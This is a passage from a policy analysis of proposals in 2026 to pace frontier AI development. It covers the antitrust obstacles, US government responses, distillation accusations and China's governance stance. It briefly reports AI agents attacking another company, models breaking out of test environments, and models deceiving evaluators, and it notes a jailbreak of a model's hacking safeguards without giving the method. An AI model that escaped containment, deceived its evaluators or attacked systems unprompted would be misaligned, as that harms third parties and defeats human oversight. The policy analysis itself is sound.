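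Sinha placed Amodei's essay in this last case. In the model, the player behind stops racing if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if it has fewer chips. If the model is right, the United States should spend more effort persuading Chinese leaders that AI could escape their control too. Sinha counted three paragraphs on chips in the essay and only one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. But the model leaves out that chip controls could delay China even without changing its leaders' minds, because racing requires chips.

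The Cold War offers some support for Amodei's position. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the SALT talks, and the two sides still reached an agreement in 1972. But they were roughly equal in long-range missiles, so a cap did not keep either behind the other. A limit on the pace of AI development would apply to two unequal countries, and continued chip controls would make it harder for the weaker one to catch up.

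Whether the aims are compatible therefore depends on how much Washington asks for. China has its own reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, and could agree to a ban while the chip controls stayed in place. It would have much less reason to accept a joint research limit that preserved an American lead. Washington would probably have to include the chip controls in the bargain to get such a limit, and Amodei's wish to keep them suggests that he was not offering to trade them.

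Other critics accepted pressure on China but wanted the United States to try a deal first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China was probably necessary. Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show Beijing that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American companies should resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington looked for ways to slow China down. This plan gives China a clearer reason to negotiate, but the United States would lose more if the negotiations failed. Lifland also thought that Amodei had come to rely too much on a domestic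 slowdown, since Amodei's November essay seldom mentioned international coordination.

### The other executives

Amodei's main competitors backed him within a day. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) counted Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among his supporters. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Alberto reported that Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing attacked the proposal as Cold War thinking.

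Musk's support is the hardest to interpret. He wrote that "Dario is right", but according to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company had called Trump a month earlier to stop a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, objecting that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. These positions are consistent if Musk wants everyone to slow down but distrusts an organisation that his competitors might control. He did not say how much his own company would slow down, and Sinha noted that none of the three laboratory heads who endorsed the essay had named a rate.

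Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke out against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so it could lose business if they trained less. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, criticised the plan. He wrote that a few "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology under a waiver of competition law, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

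Altman gave the most concrete description of pacing in practice when he told the UN Security Council that developers should make a strong case for human control before training. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, in which the developer explains why a system is safe and gives evidence for each claim. OpenAI had already done something similar in August, when it held back its largest training run until smaller ones had provided evidence.

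A safety case comes earlier than Amodei's checkpoints, which would apply once a model had shown a dangerous ability. It could prevent a company from creating a model that becomes dangerous during training. But the evidence has to come from smaller or older models, and a larger one may behave differently. The pace would also depend on the standard of proof, because a company that accepted weak evidence could prepare a safety case for every run and hardly slow down.

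### Whether competition law allows it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including price fixing and bare agreements among competitors to produce less. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warned that a court could treat a promise by rivals to improve their models more slowly as an agreement to produce less. The court would then be unlikely to allow it, even for a compelling safety reason.

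A 1978 Supreme Court case shows why safety makes a poor antitrust defence. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and judges could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

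Developers have more freedom to cooperate in other ways. A company can slow down by itself, and several can fund joint safety research as long as each sets its own timetable. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Developers could warn one another about weaknesses in their models in the same way. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of development are much riskier to discuss.

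The officials who enforce antitrust law doubted that companies needed an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for new regulations and an exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department, invited laboratories to bring him specific concerns. Even OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which the three companies had already been doing for several weeks.

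Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A narrow waiver might let companies compare test results but not agree to delay their next models. The broader exemption would be more useful for slowing development, but companies could also abuse it more easily.

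Official reassurance would not fully protect the companies either, because private plaintiffs can sue under the same law. Nine days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argued that slower development could harm paying subscribers. Supporting one another's essays in public is weak evidence of a secret agreement, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

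Competition law therefore mainly obstructs Amodei's second step, and only when companies try to take that step by private agreement. Companies are allowed to lobby together for a law that slows them all down. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and Congress wrote it into law, American developers would be obeying a statute and would need no waiver.

### What companies had done by December

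Evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic by the end of November, according to Amodei's second essay. OpenAI had also committed to hosting evaluators. Zvi welcomed both moves but judged that neither company was giving the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because each had trade secrets to protect. Evaluators with limited access can still find careless practices, but they are less able to confirm that a company has kept to a limit on development speed.

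Anthropic also announced two new measures on 30 November (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Amodei wanted Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait limits how often the self-improvement cycle can repeat. If every model had to wait 14 days before working on its successor, a company could complete at most 26 cycles a year, however fast its models worked. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lower that maximum to between four and six. Anthropic's 14 days would make little difference to a company that takes months to build each model, and would matter only if the cycle became very fast. A company could also continue its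 research with the previous model during the wait.

The six-week delay is a more immediate sacrifice, but Amodei had hoped to gain at least a year, about nine times as long. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

In addition to these measures, his November essay proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier development. He argued that the law should set a minimum that states could exceed and leave companies liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Keeping companies liable partly answers critics who suspected that they wanted regulation to protect them from lawsuits.

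By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had taken only separate steps to slow down. The leading developers had announced no joint limit on training or research, and Congress had passed no law to impose one.

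## How the United States government responded

An American company can slow down its own research, but only the US government can make an agreement with China. When Altman backed Amodei's essay in September 2026, he wrote that developers should begin by themselves and that "where we will need the help of our government is for international coordination" (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). President Trump rejected new limits on AI on 14 September, but his administration took up some of the companies' other requests.

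### Who decides

The president decides whether to negotiate, and a formal treaty would also need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The Commerce Department contains both CAISI, which tests models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. It would therefore help write a common standard with China while also deciding which chips China could buy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, speaks for the administration on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handles the trade truce with Beijing, and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies worry about military uses and hacking.

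These offices often want different things. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to a listed company, and officials usually refuse one. But the Commerce Department held off on listing them to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). By June 2026, it had added nobody to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

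Trade mattered more than security in that decision, and AI safety played no visible part. A company that wants cooperation with China has to persuade officials who are already balancing other goals. It can offer them public support, technical staff, evidence about foreign competitors and early access to its models, but these are all more useful for domestic policy than for diplomacy.

### From Biden to Trump

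President Biden pursued safety talks and export controls together. In 2023, he obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies in July and eight more in September, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki. In October, his administration tightened the chip controls it had introduced a year earlier. A month later, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in 2024. Before the Geneva meeting, American officials said their technology restrictions were not negotiable.

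Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025. At an AI summit in Paris the following month, the United States declined to sign the declaration, which China signed. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

In March 2025, the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, accusing it of developing AI models and chips for military use (Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*). Altman had asked researchers at the academy's conference in 2023 to help make AI safe. An American company would now need a licence to send the academy software or technology for AI safety work.

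At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where Altman again called for a body like the IAEA, Kratsios argued for national control. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarised part of his message as "the rejection of global governance". The administration also proposed a national AI law that would override state laws and create no new regulators, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Without a regulator, the United States would struggle to enforce an international standard even if it agreed to one.

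The administration does support international agreements that fit this policy. In 2026, it persuaded every G20 member, including China, to endorse the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text that encourages governments to regulate AI lightly and avoid creating new agencies.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind on an AI model.

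Officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that kept Fable's users from using the hacking abilities of its underlying model, Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one narrow case and could get similar help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. The company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

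Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the motive was revenge or an extreme view of national security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop Britons from using an American model.

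The government lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Anthropic offered several things officials wanted in return for a calmer relationship. It would let federal agencies test new frontier models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic hoped this could become "the beginning of a template for effective global coordination".

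Foreign governments had reason to doubt such a template, because American officials had just cut off users in every other country, including allies, without publishing the standard that Anthropic had failed to meet. On 1 July, the day after the restrictions ended, Altman proposed his international forum, which would give AI access to countries that followed its rules. OpenAI could not guarantee that access if the Commerce Department could withdraw it within hours.

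### Trump's answer to the slowdown

Trump was at first fairly open to safeguards. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States could put "guardrails" on AI. But he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026).

The next day, he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He blamed the calls for limits on a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* reported that he also accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". In the same post, he claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*). The June restrictions support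 his claim about existing powers, at least for US-based companies, but they do not reach Chinese developers, which was why Altman had asked for help.

Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents later that month, but Trump ruled out closer cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led by a year or more and mentioned estimates of up to two years, well above the figures from Raschka and Sacks.

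If Trump's figure is right, it undermines his case against a slowdown, because by Amodei's reasoning a lead of more than a year would leave room for a pause of several months. Trump wanted to keep the whole lead. After the summit, he also told reporters that working with Xi on regulation would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to Babel's *Трамп заявив, що не хоче співпрацювати з Китаєм у регулюванні ШІ*, which cited Reuters.

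Trump had not changed his mind by 19 November, when he met Xi again at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Benton, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The American rule on overseas data centres took effect the same day. VOA reported that, under Commerce Department guidance issued on 1 December, some operators already serving Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so.

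### The White House accord

Trump signed a voluntary agreement on AI guardrails two weeks after dismissing new guardrails. AI had become a problem for his party before the November elections because many voters opposed new data centres and feared for their jobs. The agreement let him respond without asking Congress for a law.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the six signatories promised internal controls and several layers of checks on them. The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and AI systems that break into computers without being told to. They apply both while a company trains a model and after its release, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, and the text allows for the possibility that Congress will later make the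 measures law.

None of these commitments mentions China or requires anything of another country. The accord refers to a positive future for "the American people and the world", but press accounts of the one-page text describe no other international element. Trump brought up China himself at the signing and said there would be "a winner and a loser".

The accord gives the developers part of what they asked for. Its outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the accord does not promise the continuing, employee-like access he wanted. It also sets no limit on the pace of development. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times, but he did not explain what the committee would do.

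According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that the companies must have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before anyone has settled what they should check.

American standards could become a starting point for international ones only if other countries can read them. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the confidential framework for reviewing new models under his June order. The letter focused mainly on domestic accountability, but secrecy also keeps foreign governments from copying the tests or comparing their own results with them.

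### The dispute over distillation

The companies had more success when they asked for help against Chinese competitors. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and were harvesting its models' answers. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

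Kratsios repeated the accusation on 23 April in a memo to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The House was also considering a bill against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Michigan Public (2026) that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests was like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought the government could help companies share information, but that Trump might not want to upset Xi before visiting Beijing in May.

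On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly used.

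The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies allegedly created fake accounts, sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying information, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one. The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the data it had obtained this way. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of accusing Beijing of ordering them.

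China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. The ministry argued that Washington was treating the interests of individual companies as national security by using security agencies to make the charge (Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*). It threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies, but also said it was ready to discuss AI in the governments' planned dialogue.

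The ministry's general defence of distillation does not address the specific complaint about fake accounts and evaded limits, because a company can break its supplier's terms to use a technique that is legal and common. But American developers have a commercial interest in making the accusation, and only they can see much of the traffic it is based on. They also face lawsuits from writers and artists who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission. Anthropic's own count has since grown to nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, according to The Business Times.

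The dispute made it harder to persuade officials in Beijing and Washington to cooperate. Amodei published his essay four days after the advisory, so Chinese officials heard a request for joint restraint from a company that had just helped build a case against Chinese developers. In Washington, the charge supported the view that Chinese companies would break any rule they accepted. The dispute also showed that American officials will encourage competitors to work together for some purposes. The three agencies wanted AI companies to share information about distillation, while antitrust officials were suspicious of the same companies' request to coordinate a slowdown.

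### Congress and the November elections

Members of Congress have done more to restrict China's access to AI than to seek common rules with China. The House bill on distillation and the three chip bills that Amodei supports would all make it harder for China to develop AI. An earlier Senate bill that never became law, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, would have directed officials to seek a coalition on AI standards, but with like-minded governments.

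Three newer proposals would regulate American frontier AI more strictly, as Transformer described in December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their main measures are domestic, but they could help with an international agreement. For example, the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, so American officials would have a legal way to carry out a joint limit if they negotiated one.

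Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses to override a veto. The new majority can also hold hearings and give CAISI more money.

The elections did less to improve the chances of a deal with China. Congress cannot make a president negotiate, and Democrats are not offering Beijing easier terms. According to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, they criticised Trump's September summit with Xi and warned him against loosening restrictions on chip sales. A Democratic Congress might therefore regulate American developers more strictly but leave a future president less to offer China in return for stricter regulation of its own developers.

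### Whether only the United States would comply

Many opponents expect China to sign an agreement and ignore it. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* made this case against the employees' letter of July 2026. It compared a pacing agreement to the Paris climate agreement of 2015, under which the United States promised large, early cuts in emissions while China promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030. The article argued that inspectors could not check AI development across a country as large and closed as China, so an agreement would slow down only the United States.

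The Paris agreement is a poor example of Chinese cheating, because China had promised little. Each government chose its own target, and none faced a penalty for missing it. China reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar capacity in 2024, so the article was wrong to call it idle, although its emissions kept growing for years after it signed. The United States was also free to leave, and has done so twice under Trump.

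The comparison is more useful as a warning about unequal terms. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by setting the same limit for both countries, starting only when both had accepted inspections, and ending if either refused them. A country that discovered a breach after six months could leave and resume its research at once, but it would still have lost six months.

Climate change and AI also give countries different incentives. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so it gains by leaving the cuts to others. Losing control of an AI system, however, may first harm the country that trained it, which gives that country a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do, provided its leaders believe in the danger. The Dossier doubted that such fears had spread in China as they had in America. Senior Chinese officials do warn about AI, but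 the security minister's essay that September was largely about foreign powers using it against China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A government with that fear could support limits on American models and still want faster progress at home.

The risk to the United States would depend on what it signed. If China failed to report an AI incident, the United States would miss a warning but would not have slowed its own research. If China secretly broke a limit on training, it could gain months on American companies that obeyed it. The Dossier therefore raises a serious objection to joint pacing without reliable inspections, but gives little reason to refuse shared tests or incident notification.

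## How China's government and developers responded

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out Beijing's own terms for international rules on AI in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023, almost three years before Amodei asked for China's cooperation. The terms allow for common safety tests but would be hard to reconcile with an organisation run from Washington.

### Equal rights to develop AI

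The ministry wrote that every country should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, as well as unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The ministry named no country, but the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China that month.

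On safety, the ministry wanted countries to set up a testing system based on levels of risk. It also wanted developers to keep AI under human control and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. Countries would decide by consensus, and the United Nations would host discussions about an international institution to govern AI. American developers have asked for several of the same things. But the initiative has no thresholds, deadlines or inspections, so a government could endorse all of it without changing what any company does.

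At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, early warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). In the next sentence, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others.

That second request is about American export controls and blacklists, which Washington justifies on security grounds. Catherine Thorbecke argued in a Korea Times column, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, that Chinese officials fear AI safety could become another justification for such restrictions. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety discussions might turn into an attempt to contain China's technology.

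Beijing also defines national security very broadly. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", according to KPBS. Including ideology weakens any complaint from Beijing that others define security too widely. Beijing may also want controls of its own. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentioned press reports that China might restrict access to some of its open models.

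### An organisation in Shanghai

China first proposed its alternative to an American-led body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. In June 2026, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described WAICO as a platform for countries to work together on innovation and share the benefits of AI.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the UN secretary-general attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). None of the 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

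China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

China has also invited the United States to join WAICO. Before the November APEC summit in Shenzhen, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* notes that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, Trump's initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains against China. At the summit, Trump argued against global regulation of AI, so he is unlikely to accept the invitation.

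WAICO does not yet provide what the American developers asked for. The foreign ministry described WAICO's aims as cooperation, governance and safe development, and did not mention tests, inspections or any power over model releases. Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries. In his July speech, Xi offered those countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. This help could be valuable to a country without an AI industry, but it does not affect whether Anthropic or Moonshot releases a dangerous model.

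Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She added that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations had not been particularly successful, though this offer was more attractive than most.

Washington has much the same reason to distrust WAICO as Beijing has to distrust an American-led body. China proposed the organisation and hosts it, and Russia had to notify the Chinese government that it had accepted the agreement. As long as the United States stays out, nearly every frontier developer outside China will be outside WAICO too.

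### Why Beijing would reject American leadership

Amodei's June plan conflicts with more of China's stated principles than any other plan. He wanted a coalition of democracies to deny chips to its adversaries and admit China only if it gave up AI-powered repression. The 2023 initiative opposes exclusive groups, ideological divisions and coercive measures, which would cover both the coalition and its chip policy. Hassabis's proposal would have allowed an American organisation in which Beijing had no seat to test Chinese models.

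OpenAI's September proposal is easier to reconcile with Chinese principles, because each government would decide for itself whether to turn the standards into law. But CAISI, which has instructions to ensure American dominance, would lead the writing of the standards, and China might have little part in it.

Lehane's May offer of a seat for China came closest to what Beijing says it wants. If "led by the United States" meant only that Washington would call the first meeting, and members would then decide by consensus, China could join without abandoning its position. It probably could not join if American officials chose the tests and the staff. Lehane's comparison with the IAEA helps his case here, since that agency reports to the United Nations and many governments sit on its board.

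The terms of any agreement also matter. A shared test for biological weapons would not violate Beijing's principles, but a joint limit that preserved the American lead would be hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI. China might accept a cap that let it catch up first, but Amodei and Trump both want to keep the American lead.

China prefers a procedure in which every member must agree to a standard, so any member could delay it. A test of models' hacking skills could be out of date before all the governments agree to it. Beijing has not explained how a consensus body would keep pace with models that improve every few months.

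### The replies to Amodei's essay

The foreign ministry is the only Chinese ministry clearly on record as responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, Reuters asked at the ministry's press conference about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Guo had responded to the way Amodei framed China and had taken no position on any method of pacing. Beijing therefore criticised the appeal but did not reject embedded evaluators, checkpoints or a joint limit.

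The commerce ministry's supposed reply is more doubtful. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before Amodei published, in a statement about the American accusations of distillation. That statement described Washington's advisory as further proof of technological hegemony and of an attempt to monopolise computing power. The ministry opposed the policies that Amodei supports, but these words are not evidence of what it thought of his essay.

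The harshest language came from state media. In an editorial on 13 September, the *Global Times*, a newspaper in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial's charge that Amodei wanted to protect an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. The editorial also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, a danger Amodei had warned of himself. The newspaper's editorials are often sharper in tone than diplomats' statements and do not commit the government to a policy.

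The next day, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) added the views of Chinese researchers, whom Stan also quotes. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while asking for limits on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. A Chinese official who agreed with Liu would read Amodei's essay as a guide to American strategy, even though Trump rejected its main request.

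Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society turned Xiang's objection into a practical question, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also denied China advanced computing power. The question is fairly easy to answer for incident notification, because a government can report a runaway AI agent regardless of which chips it is allowed to buy. Amodei had no comparable answer for a joint limit on development.

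### What China regulates

Chinese officials had different worries when they wrote most of the country's AI rules. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that they did not want AI to produce deepfakes of political leaders or give the "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. They also worried about chatbots that make people emotionally dependent or harm children, and about unrest that could threaten the Communist Party's rule. These worries explain much of what China's registration, testing and labelling rules cover. Other rules limit how humanlike a chatbot can be.

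Some of these tests protect users, and others protect the party from criticism. Neither kind would necessarily reveal that a model could help someone attack a power grid. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square might still be very good at finding weaknesses in software.

TC260 now addresses more of the dangers that worry American developers. The third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework lists recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. The committee also asks developers to check safety during training, when most of China's binding rules do not yet apply. According to The Indian Express, in July it published a guide to using AI agents securely, and in September it consulted on a guide to developing them.

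All of these documents are non-binding guidance, but the committee's guidance can still affect what companies do. Companies used its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, which were also not formally binding, to prepare the assessments they file with the regulator. Officials could add the new risks to the same process without waiting for a new law.

### How close Beijing thinks the danger is

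Chan argued that Chinese policymakers see runaway AI as a distant problem mainly because of chips. Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself, but they have less computing power and make slower progress, so they expect very rapid self-improvement to be far away. Officials seem to agree, and concentrate on securing supplies and spreading AI through the economy. The leaders of Chinese AI companies do not usually warn of human extinction, as Altman and Amodei have. Chan asked why they would accept a slowdown when they see no crisis coming and are trying to catch up.

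If he is right, the export controls that slow Chinese developers down, as Amodei wants, may also delay the experience that would convince Chinese leaders to negotiate. OpenAI became more cautious after its own agents attacked another company. A developer with too little compute to run hundreds of such agents is less likely to have a similar scare.

Some evidence, including from Chan himself, suggests that Beijing's view is changing. In July, Xi spoke of refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati found no earlier public record of Xi using that phrase specifically about AI, although Xi had raised the risk in January when discussing future technologies in general. On 1 September, China's cyberspace regulator urged vigilance about frontier models that get around the controlled environments meant to contain them. One of its senior officials warned of "extreme loss of control" and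 cited the American break-outs, which Chinese state media had covered widely.

American models have also made the danger of hacking more concrete. Chan pointed to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, and to an American security company that used AI to build an experimental tool for taking over accounts on WeChat, which about 1.4 billion people use each month. Chen warned in the September essay that foreign organisations could now find software weaknesses on a large scale and carry out complex attacks on China's infrastructure.

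It is less certain how much these statements prove. Arcesati noted that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, protection from hackers or reliance on Chinese technology, as well as control over what a model does. An essay published in the party's main theoretical journal the day before Xi's speech used the word even more broadly, to include preserving human judgment. But Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from secondary ones, and Arcesati thought "inherent" might refer to flaws in the models themselves.

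Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group linked the change to China's progress in AI. When Chinese models were far behind, she wrote for DigiChina, officials thought rules for applications were enough and gave the safety of the underlying models a low priority. They paid more attention to it as the models approached the frontier. She added that China may also want to lead on AI governance, which requires showing that it shares other countries' concerns.

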